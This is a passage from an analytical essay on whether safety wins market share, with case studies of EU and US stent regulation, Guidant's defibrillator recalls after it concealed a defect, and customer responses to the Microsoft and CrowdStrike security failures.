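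A company that ran a long trial voluntarily would often have lost money on it. In Grennan and Town's model, the extra profit manufacturers make from better-informed doctors is often smaller than the cost of the trial, which Grennan and Town estimate at $1.6 million a month. Patients receive much of the benefit. Trials are also risky, as CoStar shows, because a manufacturer doesn't know beforehand whether the results will help its product or ruin it.

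Launching early with little evidence also had limits as a strategy. A researcher on a separate study of device safety told the cardiology news service TCTMD that European doctors seemed to be "waiting for the clinical results from the US" (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*). He concluded that quick approval might not be good for business. His conclusion is a little too strong, because stents that never reached the United States still made up 23 per cent of European use.

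### How long the trials should be

Longer trials reduce the risk that doctors choose an inferior stent, but they also delay good stents and discourage some companies from entering the market. Grennan and Town estimated the total benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers at different trial lengths. The benefit was highest when trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, where it was 4 to 6 per cent greater than under the European rules. American requirements were close to this length.

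Europe had less to gain from longer trials than these figures suggest because it could use the American results without paying for them. Once the model includes this, the best extra trial length for Europe falls to between 6 and 13 months and the gain to between 1 and 3 per cent. A gain of 1 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from zero. European leniency worked tolerably well partly because American regulators were strict. If the United States had dropped its extra testing, the total benefit in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 per cent.

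The estimate is sensitive to the cost of trials. If they cost twice as much, and the expense deterred companies, the best amount of extra testing would be about 7 months. If they cost five times as much, no extra testing would be worthwhile. Grennan and Town also leave out any effect on early research. Both regions already tried to keep plainly unsafe stents off the market, so they compare different amounts of evidence that a stent works well. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a country with no safety checks.

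### Later safety alerts

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) looked more directly at harm in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues* reports that 206 of them won approval in both Europe and the United States, and that 63 per cent of those 206 were approved in Europe first.

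Regulators or manufacturers issued safety alerts or recalls for 27 per cent of the devices approved first in Europe and 14 per cent of those approved first in the United States. After adjusting for other differences, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the European-first devices were nearly three times as likely to have an alert or recall. Companies may have taken their riskier designs to Europe first because they expected difficulty getting FDA approval. If so, some of the difference comes from the devices rather than the approval checks, but the FDA's rules would still have kept those designs away from American patients for longer.

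Earlier evidence was thin and partisan. The Boston Consulting Group had found no difference between European and American recalls of devices sold in both regions. The FDA responded with a list of 12 devices that Europe had approved but it had not, four of which had seriously harmed patients. Neither comparison is convincing, because the first leaves out devices that the FDA kept off the market and the second uses examples that the FDA chose itself. A 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, shows how hard it was to get better evidence in Europe. Researchers asked the makers of 192 devices involved in British safety alerts for basic details, such as who had approved the device and on what clinical evidence. Four makers, or 2 per cent, provided the data.

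Strict review wasn't always slower. The orthopaedics blog OrthoBuzz (2016) pointed out that in Hwang's data the FDA approved orthopaedic devices faster than Europe did.

None of these comparisons includes sales. A manufacturer can lose customers because of a recall, as the makers of implanted defibrillators did in 2005, but Hwang and colleagues don't show that companies with safer devices gained customers.

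### Pioneers and small companies pay the most

The first company to bring a new kind of device to the FDA waits longer than those that follow. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* describes a study of 30 years of approvals by Ariel Stern, then at Harvard Business School, which found that the process was costly for pioneers. In the version she published in 2017, pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than later entrants. She put the cost of such a delay at no less than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

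Reviews became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology had little to do with the delay. Much of the pioneer's burden therefore seems to come from not knowing what the agency will ask for. Later companies can read the guidelines that the pioneer's application helped to produce. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, presumably because they found the wait harder to finance.

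To study what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules, Rogers compared device types that the agency had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved. After a move from Class III to Class II, the number of patents and new devices at least doubled. New companies had entered the average device type about once every ten years before the move, and entered about seven times as often afterwards. The least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850 per cent and the most experienced by about 50 per cent, though the least experienced started from a very low base.

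The percentages are large because the base is small. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, reports a rise of 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5. The FDA also made only 12 such moves on its own initiative. Still, the increase is consistent with Thomas's finding that strict drug rules favoured the largest companies. Heavy requirements had been protecting companies that already knew how to satisfy the FDA, whether or not their devices were safer than those of the companies that stayed out.

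Moves from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on entry, but the price of procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent. Rogers could match only 15 of the 56 relevant device types to procedures. When human experts did the matching instead of an AI model, the estimated fall was about 13 per cent.

After moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in reports of serious harm, though his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. After moves from Class II to Class I, reports of hospitalisation surprisingly fell by 61 to 71 per cent. He attributes this fall to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, manufacturers of Class II devices could often defend themselves against injury claims by showing that they had complied with FDA rules, and they lost that defence when the FDA removed the rules. Large companies, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit,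 improved more than small ones. In 2015, the FDA deregulated another group of devices, whose makers had already lost this defence, and safety didn't change.

This is decent evidence that liability can replace some kinds of approval, but it applies to a select group of products. The FDA relaxed the rules for devices it already considered low-risk for their class, and Rogers found the best safety results among decades-old technologies, which are very different from a new heart valve. The reports of harm are also an imperfect measure because they depend on hospitals and companies submitting them, and Rogers could only sometimes adjust for how often doctors used the devices.

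### Did strict rules make American companies leaders?

American companies are prominent in high-risk devices, and the United States long had stricter rules for them than Europe. When the FDA approved Medtronic's Endeavor stent, for example, it compared the product with stents from Boston Scientific and Johnson & Johnson. All three companies were then based in the United States.

The order of events doesn't settle whether the rules helped. Medtronic was founded in 1949 and was selling pacemakers well before the 1976 law, and Johnson & Johnson is much older. Boston Scientific, founded in 1979, grew under the strict system. Grennan and Town's figures begin in 2004, so they can't show whether American companies gained market share after 1976 or after Europe adopted its lighter system in 1993. Showing that would require several decades of data on companies' shares of the same device markets.

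The American and European device markets were similar in size in 2010, with sales of about $150 billion in the United States and $130 billion in the European Union. But prices were lower in Europe, so Grennan and Town say the United States was the more attractive market to enter, other things being equal. A company that already had a sales force in the United States had an advantage in the most profitable market.

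Regulation wasn't always the reason for that advantage. Europe had more suppliers of artery-widening balloons than the United States, even though the two had similar rules for them. Grennan and Town suggest that some manufacturers lacked an American sales network, and they mention that Biotronik, a German company, had difficulty building one. A European stent maker could therefore stay out of the United States for commercial reasons, and anyone who simply counted companies would wrongly attribute its absence to the FDA.

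Access to money also matters. Sixteen extra months of trials at $1.6 million a month cost about $26 million, which a start-up must raise before its first American sale. The United States has long had much more venture capital than Europe, so American start-ups were better placed to survive a strict approval system. The high prices may have attracted that capital, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

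American companies also benefited from Europe's leniency. They could sell a stent in Europe while the American trial was running, then enter their home market with the results. Strict rules at home may have made them stronger, but they sold many of their early devices under Europe's lighter rules. The American record therefore can't show how an industry would fare if every large market were strict.

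### Europe's stricter regulation and its revision

The European Union adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, with a separate regulation for diagnostic tests. The device rules took effect in 2021, although many older products can stay on sale under their existing certificates until 2027 or 2028. Manufacturers now need more clinical evidence, and authorities supervise notified bodies more closely. Notified bodies must also make unannounced factory visits, which might have caught PIP. On LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town called the stronger clinical requirements a step in the right direction, at least judging by the evidence on stents.

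The change removed much of the reason to launch in Europe first, because Europe's main attraction was quick approval and prices were already higher in the United States. Rogers describes the more lenient European rules as lasting "until recently". Companies now have good reason to start with the FDA, and many have probably done so. Comparing the number of devices that won American approval ahead of their CE mark before and after 2021 would show how much launches have shifted to the United States.

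Industry complaints are easier to find than such a count. In *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe’s complex Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe blames the new rules for certification bottlenecks, fewer products for patients and "unsustainable pressure" on small and medium-sized companies. It has an interest in lighter regulation, but its point about small companies agrees with what Stern and Rogers found in the United States. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), the association also asks the EU to accept a shared international audit of manufacturers' quality systems, partly to make the European market more attractive.

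The European Commission has accepted part of the criticism. Its evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout 2026, *Medical devices*), and on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify both regulations. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of some devices, end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, set predictable deadlines for notified bodies and create a special route for breakthrough devices. Most of these changes concern delay and uncertainty more than the amount of evidence a company needs. If Stern is right about what makes review expensive, predictable deadlines could help new companies without lowering the standard.

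RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. In December 2026, EU governments agreed on their own position, which would also end routine recertification for most products. Higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves would be reassessed once, five years after their first assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Negotiations on the final law can begin once the full Parliament adopts its position.

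TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, welcomed some of the progress but warned in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members would lose some of the fees they earn from those checks.

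## Implanted defibrillators: market share after the recalls of 2005

Even a long approval trial gives little information about how often an implant will fail years later. The defibrillator market shows how customers respond when they learn about such failures. Three American companies, Medtronic, Guidant and St. Jude Medical, dominated the world market in 2005, and Guidant then had a sudden and very public failure.

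### Why doctors can't see the failure rate

A surgeon places the defibrillator under the skin of the chest. If the heart starts to beat chaotically, the device delivers a shock to restore a normal rhythm. The hospital pays, the doctor usually chooses the brand, and the patient has little say, as Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues (2006) explain in *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation*. (Guidant commissioned the panel and supplied its documents, but the report is critical of the company.)

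A defibrillator with a hidden fault may seem fine until the patient needs a shock. If it fails then, the patient dies of the heart disease the device was meant to treat, and the manufacturer may never get the device back to examine. Myerburg and colleagues add that approval trials are too small and too short to detect rare faults.

As with stents, doctors see too few failures among their own patients to rank the brands. A doctor who fits 100 defibrillators a year would expect to see one failure every ten years with a brand that fails in 1 patient in 1,000, and one every five years with a brand that fails in 2 in 1,000.

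Manufacturers published some figures. The trade news service BioWorld reported that Medtronic sent its 177-page reliability report for 2006 to more than 27,000 doctors. But the industry had no uniform performance standards or consistent way of tracking faults, so doctors couldn't reliably compare one company's numbers with another's.

### Three years of silence

In April 2002 and again that November, Guidant changed how it made the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, a defibrillator that could short-circuit just as it was about to deliver a shock. The company didn't retrieve the old stock, and over about a year doctors implanted some 4,000 more of the uncorrected devices, 1,300 of which Guidant had shipped from its own inventory.

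Guidant reported the defect to the FDA but didn't tell doctors or patients. It had concluded that surgery to replace a device was more dangerous than the fault. That risk might justify leaving an old device in place, but not implanting one in a new patient when a corrected version exists.

Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a genetic heart disease, died in March 2005 after his Guidant defibrillator, a Prizm 2, short-circuited. His doctors urged Guidant to warn other doctors, but the company refused. It wrote to doctors only in late May, as the *New York Times* was publishing the story, and by then it knew of more than 25 failures. On 17 June it recalled about 29,000 devices at the FDA's urging (Meier, 2005, *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices*). The recall included two other models that had also short-circuited. Further recalls and warnings eventually covered 88,000 defibrillators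 and over 200,000 pacemakers.

Johnson & Johnson agreed in December 2004 to buy Guidant for $25.4 billion. After the recalls it cut its offer by about $4 billion, but Boston Scientific then outbid it, agreeing in January 2006 to pay $27 billion (European Commission, 2006). Guidant's shareholders therefore got more than Johnson & Johnson had offered before the recalls. Both bidders were keen to buy Guidant because defibrillator sales had risen 24 per cent in 2004 and it was very hard for a new company to enter the market (Sun Journal, *Crowded heart market*, 2005).

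### Guidant's sales before and after

Nobody seems to have published a consistent series of market shares for the three companies, so the table relies on quarterly sales. Guidant (2006) gives the sales figures for late 2005 and the percentage declines from 2004, from which one can calculate the 2004 figures. The later sales figures come from Boston Scientific, which took over the business in April 2006.

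| Quarter | Worldwide defibrillator sales ($ million) | US defibrillator sales ($ million) | Approximate worldwide share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2004 | 459 | 353 | 32–39% |
| Q4 2005 | 372 | 272 | 26% |
| Q3 2006 | 315 | 221 | 22% |
| Q4 2006 | 356 | 250 | 24% |

The last three shares follow from estimates that Boston Scientific gave investors in February 2007. The 2004 range is much rougher, because it assumes that the whole market grew by between 0 and 20 per cent over the following year. The upper figure is one brokerage's forecast. On these figures, Guidant lost between 6 and 13 percentage points of market share in a year.

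Guidant's competitors grew quickly. St. Jude's defibrillator sales in the third quarter of 2005 were 68 per cent higher than a year earlier, and it had 19 to 20 per cent of the world market, according to FDAnews' *St. Jude, J&J Report Higher Third Quarter Sales*. Medtronic's defibrillator sales rose 34 per cent in roughly the same period, and Clinica's *Medtronic's ICD (implantable cardioverter defibrillator) sales leapfrog off Guidant's troubles* partly attributes the increase to the recalls.

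Guidant withdrew its main heart-failure defibrillators from sale for all of July and part of August, and some customers left because they could not buy them. The 29 per cent fall in its third-quarter US sales of defibrillators and pacemakers therefore overstates the loss of trust. The fourth quarter is better evidence because the products were back on sale. Guidant's US defibrillator sales were still 23 per cent lower than a year earlier, although the market was growing.

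St. Jude was also gaining before the scandal. *ICD Coverage Decision Decoded For The Street* (The Gray Sheet, 2005) reports that in January 2005 the company already expected its defibrillator sales to grow by half that year and to take two points of market share from Medtronic and Guidant. St. Jude later attributed its success to its own products rather than Guidant's recall. It had an obvious reason to say so, but the January forecast at least partly supports the claim.

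The low point came in the third quarter of 2006, more than a year after the first recall, and by then other causes were contributing. FDAnews' *ICD Market on the Road to Recovery, Analysts Say* quotes an analyst who blamed Boston Scientific's "relatively stale product set". Boston Scientific was waiting for the FDA to lift a warning letter about quality problems in the business before restoring its usual flow of new products. Guidant's old customers may have stayed away in 2006 because competitors had newer devices, regardless of what they thought of Guidant's honesty.

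Doctors also became more cautious about defibrillators from every manufacturer. St. Jude's sales grew by only 9 per cent in 2006, according to MPO, a trade magazine for device manufacturers. Guidant's silence therefore also hurt companies that had no part in it, much as DNA suppliers fear an accident at a competitor would hurt them.

Boston Scientific slowly won back much of the lost share. Its sales of defibrillators and pacemakers were $2.12 billion in 2007, still below the $2.28 billion in sales Guidant's business had in 2005. By March 2010 it had close to 30 per cent of the defibrillator market, according to an investment analyst in MPR News' *Stumbles plague Boston Scientific* (2010).

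### Later failures at the other manufacturers

Medtronic had a recall of its own on 15 October 2007, because its Sprint Fidelis lead (the wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart) could fracture. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that doctors had implanted more than 268,000 of these leads since March 2005. Medtronic was therefore selling the Fidelis while it gained from Guidant's recalls, and some doctors who switched to Medtronic for safety probably implanted a lead that it later recalled.

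Customers seem to have switched manufacturers again. Boston Scientific's sales of defibrillators and pacemakers rose 11 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2007, according to its *2007 Annual Report* (2008). But the FDA had also lifted its warning letter that year, and sales had been weak in the quarter used for comparison. Medtronic later told investors that its share was stabilising after challenges from both competitors (The Gray Sheet's *Medtronic Tells Investors Its ICD Market Share Is Recovering*). That statement implies Medtronic had lost share, but it doesn't give the size of the loss or how much of it the Fidelis caused.

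St. Jude then recalled its Riata leads. NEJM's *What Are the Lessons of the Riata ICD Lead Recall?* (2012) credits the cardiologist Robert Hauser with first drawing attention to Guidant's fault. Hauser also wrote about the later lead failures. It apparently took a persistent outsider to find patterns that ordinary customers couldn't see. It is unclear how the recall affected St. Jude's sales, and therefore whether its customers left.

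A later paperwork mistake is a useful comparison to the 2005 recalls. In March 2010, Boston Scientific stopped selling its defibrillators for about a month because it hadn't obtained FDA approval for some manufacturing changes. Fierce Biotech's *Study: St. Jude, Medtronic could benefit from Boston Sci woes* reports that the company told doctors patient safety wasn't at issue. Doctors switched to Medtronic and St. Jude anyway, because their patients needed devices.

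Goldman Sachs forecast that the two competitors would keep 80 per cent of the share that Boston Scientific lost, according to FDAnews' *Boston Scientific Faces Challenge Reclaiming ICD Market Share* (2010). Boston Scientific's defibrillator sales did rebound in the next quarter. Still, if a company could lose customers for good after a month without products, Guidant's absence in the summer of 2005 may explain more of its lasting loss than the fourth-quarter figures suggest.

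However, when a defibrillator's battery runs out, doctors generally replace the device with one of the same brand out of habit. A scandal therefore mostly affects the choice of device for new patients, and an established manufacturer keeps some of its sales even if many doctors no longer trust it.

### What recalls cost on average

Guidant's shares fell by 84 cents, or about 1 per cent, on the day of the June recall. A month later they had fallen a further 7 per cent, to $67.31, and analysts disagreed about the long-term effect on its market share (The New York Times' *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* (2005)). Johnson & Johnson's offer probably supported the price, so these falls may understate the damage investors expected.

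Small penalties seem to have been normal, though. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, studied whether the financial consequences of recalls from 2002 to 2005 were severe enough to deter companies from selling hazardous devices. The average market penalty was not statistically significant, contrary to what they expected. The worst failures may still have drawn heavy penalties, and the penalty did vary with a company's sales, growth prospects and range of products. But investors' reactions gave manufacturers little reason to spend money on preventing ordinary recalls.

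They also found that companies that focused on research and had a broad range of products were more likely to have recalls. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of carelessness, because a company can avoid recalls by not developing new products.

Recalls may hurt companies more in other industries. In a 1985 study of cars and drugs, Jarrell and Peltzman found that shareholders lost more than companies spent on fixing the defective products. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) cite this result in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, but study how recalls affect new products. Using American medical device approvals and recalls from 2003 to 2015, they found that a company was slower to bring out modest new products after its own recall, but faster to bring out both modest and major ones after a competitor's recall.

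Ball and colleagues' main example is Guidant, which they say didn't submit its next new defibrillator to the FDA until six years after the recalls, while Medtronic and St. Jude submitted theirs in quick succession. (The six years probably exclude updates to approved devices, since Boston Scientific won American approval for two new models by early 2008.) They didn't measure sales, but their results suggest how a brief loss of trust could become a longer loss of customers, as competitors bring out better products while the recalling company's engineers are busy with repairs.

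### Punishing failure and rewarding safety

Doctors punished Guidant once they knew what it had done, but that doesn't show that they rewarded Medtronic or St. Jude for being safer. Those two companies may not have been safer. All three had safety alerts in the first half of 2005, according to *Malfunctions in implantable cardiac devices*, a commentary from that year. In February, Medtronic warned doctors about a battery fault that it thought could affect 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of one model. Guidant's estimate for the recalled Renewal devices was 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

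The important difference was probably that Medtronic had told doctors about the fault in its device and Guidant hadn't told them about its own. Doctors could plan for the Medtronic battery draining, and about 13,000 patients had the device replaced. If such disclosure counts as a safety practice, Medtronic may have won some of its new customers through safety, though doctors rewarded the disclosure only after Guidant's silence became a scandal.

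Medtronic may also have had a safer design for years. The short circuits in Guidant's devices may have come from polyimide, an insulating material that can deteriorate when moist. Medtronic said it had stopped using polyimide in the 1990s, according to a press report that the blogger bunrab (2005) copied into *October 20-28, 2005 posts*. Doctors could hardly have chosen Medtronic for this reason before 2005, because they didn't know about the short circuits.

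Customers could see how big a device was, however, and manufacturers competed to make devices smaller. Myerburg and colleagues mention a theory that Guidant's devices short-circuited because shrinking them had brought critical parts too close together. The Fidelis lead was an immediate success because it was thin. Customers apparently rewarded a reduction in size that may have made the product less reliable, at least in Guidant's case.

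Punishment also deters a company only if it expects to be caught. Guidant's US sales of defibrillators and pacemakers in the second half of 2005 were $246 million lower than a year earlier. At the company-wide gross margin of about 79 per cent reported in *Company News* (2005), that was roughly $190 million in lost profit. Manufacturing replacements for the 4,000 uncorrected devices in stock, priced at up to $25,000 each, would have cost at most about $21 million. On those numbers, keeping quiet made financial sense only if Guidant thought the chance of exposure was below about one in nine. This estimate leaves out lawsuits, fines and later losses, which would lower that threshold, and the customers Guidant might have lost by being honest, which would raise it.

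Heavy punishment for recalls can make companies less willing to announce them. A recall can damage a manager's career as well as the company's finances. Claims Journal's *Forgoing Recalls, Med Device Firms Sometimes Use Doctors to Screen for Defects* (2018) describes a study that found managers at device companies sometimes relied on doctors to screen out defective products instead of recalling them.

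Myerburg and colleagues thought openness would help business by earning trust, but they didn't want companies to use safety to win customers. They recommended that manufacturers compete on quality and share with each other anything that could protect patients, such as a better way to track faults or explain risks. A company that followed this advice would lose most of the commercial advantage of developing such a method first.

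## Microsoft and CrowdStrike: security vendors after public failures

Software companies can repair a product over the internet, without the surgery that a faulty defibrillator requires, so they have less to lose by selling it before it is secure. Microsoft and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike have both had very public failures since 2023. Unlike Guidant, neither had to stop selling, so any customers who left did so by choice.

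### Why software companies ship first

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He began with three features of the software business. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, partly because other companies then write add-ons for it. The first copy may cost millions to make, while later copies cost almost nothing. Switching programs is also expensive for customers. These features tend to give one company most of the market, so entering early is extremely important.

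Security work delays a product's launch, and strict controls annoy the outside developers whose add-ons attract customers. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational in many such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

*Switching costs*, the costs of moving to another supplier, also protect an established company. Anderson cites a theoretical result that the value of a company's customer base equals its customers' total switching costs. If 1,000 customers would each have to spend $50,000 to switch, the company could overcharge each of them by up to $50,000, or $50 million in total, before they would save money by leaving. By the same reasoning, a security failure drives away only customers who expect a safer rival to save them more than $50,000.

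Poor security often harms people other than those responsible for it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon. The law can change who bears the losses, as it did with cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

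A careful company may also gain little security from its efforts. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, finds about 10,000 bugs (Anderson writes 100,000, apparently by mistake), so there is about a 99 per cent chance that the defender has missed the one the attacker found.

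Anderson also describes managers who buy products they know to be inferior because buying from a big-name supplier protects them from blame if something goes wrong. A company can therefore gain a reputation as the safe choice simply by being large.

### Microsoft before and after its email intrusion

Windows already ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers when Bill Gates announced Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing programme in January 2002, the year after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through the company's software. Gates told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted, and Windows engineers spent weeks looking for flaws instead of writing new code. The programme improved Windows, but Microsoft had so little of the PC market left to win that its later share can't show whether customers valued the improvement.

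In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state obtained a key that Microsoft used to verify logins, and used it to forge logins to email accounts. They breached 22 organisations and had hundreds of targets, including the US commerce secretary, according to Claims Journal (2024). The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed activity logs, which Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

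The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, concluded in 2024 that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack "was preventable and should never have occurred". In its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), the Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and blamed a series of avoidable errors. It also found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

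The Board's official investigation of the failure compared Microsoft with its rivals, which gave buyers better information than they usually get about a supplier's safety. (They may get less in future, since the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.) If customers could easily act on what they learned, Microsoft should have lost business.

Microsoft's revenue rose from $212 billion in the year to June 2023 to $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Sales of its cloud computing service, Azure, grew by 34 per cent in the year to June 2025 to more than $75 billion, and were 40 per cent higher in the quarter to September 2025 than a year earlier. The effect on security products is harder to see because Microsoft's accounts don't list them separately, though the company said in January 2023 that they brought in more than $20 billion a year.

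These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but Microsoft might have grown faster without the intrusion. Much of Azure's growth came from demand for AI, which has little to do with the security of Microsoft's email.

Google tried to profit from the scandal by promoting its own office software as a more secure alternative. The claim had some independent support. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025), a summary of the American cyber-insurer's rankings, again puts Google Workspace first among email providers. But a Microsoft customer usually gets email in the same subscription as documents, meetings and staff logins, so it might well agree with the Board and still decide that leaving would cost too much.

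Microsoft started another security campaign in November 2023 and expanded it after the Board's report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier, and the company tied part of executives' pay to progress on security. Microsoft needed to repeat the instruction, which suggests that its customers had put little pressure on it to keep following the original one.

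### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs on a customer's computers and checks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs so deep inside Windows that a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to everyone without trying it on a small group first. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many customers had to repair their machines by hand.

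No attacker caused the outage, so a customer could reasonably conclude that CrowdStrike was careless about updates but still better than its rivals at stopping attacks. The company also apologised quickly and testified to Congress, whereas Guidant had kept quiet for three years about its short-circuiting defibrillators.

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company's *gross retention* was over 97 per cent in the first full quarter afterwards, down by less than half a percentage point. Gross retention is the share of subscription revenue that remains after subtracting revenue from customers who have left altogether, so a customer who stays at a large discount counts as fully retained.

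*Net retention* also reflects discounts and additional purchases by existing customers, and it fell much more. It was 119 per cent in January 2024, according to a blog post by the software data company Latka, meaning that existing customers were spending 19 per cent more than a year before. CrowdStrike reported 115 per cent on its November 2024 earnings call, where an executive described the figure as "temporarily impacted by the incident" (MarketBeat, 2024). Net retention dropped to 112 per cent in January 2025 and recovered to 115 per cent a year later.

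The effect on sales is clearest in how much annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) CrowdStrike added each autumn.

| Quarter to the end of October | Recurring revenue added ($ million) | Total recurring revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, before the outage | 223 | 3.15 |
| 2024 | 153 | 4.02 |
| 2025 | 265 | 4.92 |
| 2026 | 419 | 6.26 |

The amount added fell by 31 per cent after the outage. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a 73 per cent rise the following autumn, but this was from a very weak quarter. The 2025 figure was only 19 per cent higher than before the outage.

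### How CrowdStrike kept its customers

CrowdStrike's annual report for the year to January 2026 describes "customer commitment packages", which included discounts, additional products, services, flexible payment terms and longer subscriptions. The company acknowledges that these packages reduced some customers' yearly spending and the value of further sales. Revenue still rose, from $3.06 billion in the year to January 2024 to $3.95 billion and $4.81 billion in the following two years, but the operating loss grew from $19 million to $116 million and then $293 million. Legal costs from the outage and higher spending on sales and research contributed to the losses.

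The packages probably also made it harder for customers to leave CrowdStrike. A customer that accepts three more products as compensation has three more to replace if it changes supplier. By July 2026, 51 per cent of subscription customers used at least six products. Customers on Falcon Flex, a subscription that makes it easy to add products, accounted for $2.29 billion of the $5.84 billion in recurring revenue that CrowdStrike (2026) reported that month.

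Long contracts delayed some departures. Most customers sign up for more than a year, so only a small proportion can leave in any quarter. If every contract lasted three years and expiry dates were spread evenly, about a twelfth would come up for renewal each quarter. A drop of half a percentage point in gross retention from that quarter's renewals would then mean that about 6 per cent of the customers free to leave had left because of the outage. With one-year contracts, the figure would be 2 per cent. The early retention figures made customers look slightly more loyal than they were. CrowdStrike also keeps counting an expired subscription while it negotiates a renewal, which could hide a few more losses.

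But the delayed departures never showed up in large numbers. CrowdStrike says its subscriptions generally last one to three years, so most customers had probably faced a renewal by July 2026. Gross and net retention were rising by then.

New customers are a better test of trust than existing ones because they have no CrowdStrike products to replace. Similarly, new patients were more likely than existing ones to get a different brand of defibrillator. According to the annual report, the outage delayed new sales opportunities and customers' purchasing decisions. This is consistent with added revenue falling sharply while gross retention barely fell. But these figures don't cleanly compare new and existing customers, because added revenue includes sales to existing customers and reflects their discounts.

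Suppose a CrowdStrike customer believes a rival's product is safer and would save it $50,000 a year in expected losses, or $150,000 over a three-year contract. If switching would cost $200,000, the customer stays. A new buyer with the same opinion has no switching cost and chooses the rival. CrowdStrike could therefore have high retention even if its customers thought poorly of its safety, although many probably did think Falcon was still the best product available.

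Competitors don't seem to have gained much either. Revenue at SentinelOne, a smaller company with a similar product, grew by 47 per cent in the year to January 2024, 32 per cent the next year and a little over 20 per cent the year after. It may have won some of CrowdStrike's customers, but not enough to stop its own growth from slowing.

CrowdStrike's growth then sped up. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $1.58 billion, 28 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, attributed the previous quarter's strong results partly to the "Mythos moment", when an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking made more companies worry about security. That worry would have raised demand for security products from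 careful and careless suppliers alike, so the recovery is poor evidence that customers had come to see CrowdStrike as safe.

### Firewalls and ransomware claims

Microsoft and CrowdStrike are only two companies, and customers find it unusually hard to leave either one. Network firewalls allow a comparison of several suppliers. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a company's network, and many also provide a *virtual private network* (VPN), which lets staff connect from elsewhere. Criminals often break in through the VPN and install *ransomware*, which locks a company's files until it pays.

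Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Cisco are among the world's largest firewall sellers. SonicWall and WatchGuard are much smaller and sell mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. If safer companies won more market share in this industry, the three large companies should have better safety records than the two smaller ones.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited, but a raw count of its entries would make almost any market leader look careless. Microsoft has more entries than any other company, and Cisco and Fortinet have many more than WatchGuard. But large companies sell more products, and attackers gain more from a flaw in a product that thousands of organisations use. The catalogue also lists each flaw once, whether it had three victims or 3,000.

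Insurance claims come closer to measuring harm. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) breaks down the 2025 ransomware claims in which attackers entered through remote access, which includes VPNs. SonicWall accounted for 55 per cent, Fortinet for 17, WatchGuard for 4 and Palo Alto for 3. (At-Bay also attributes one in three of all ransomware claims to SonicWall, which is hard to reconcile with the 55 per cent unless it couldn't identify the supplier in many cases.)

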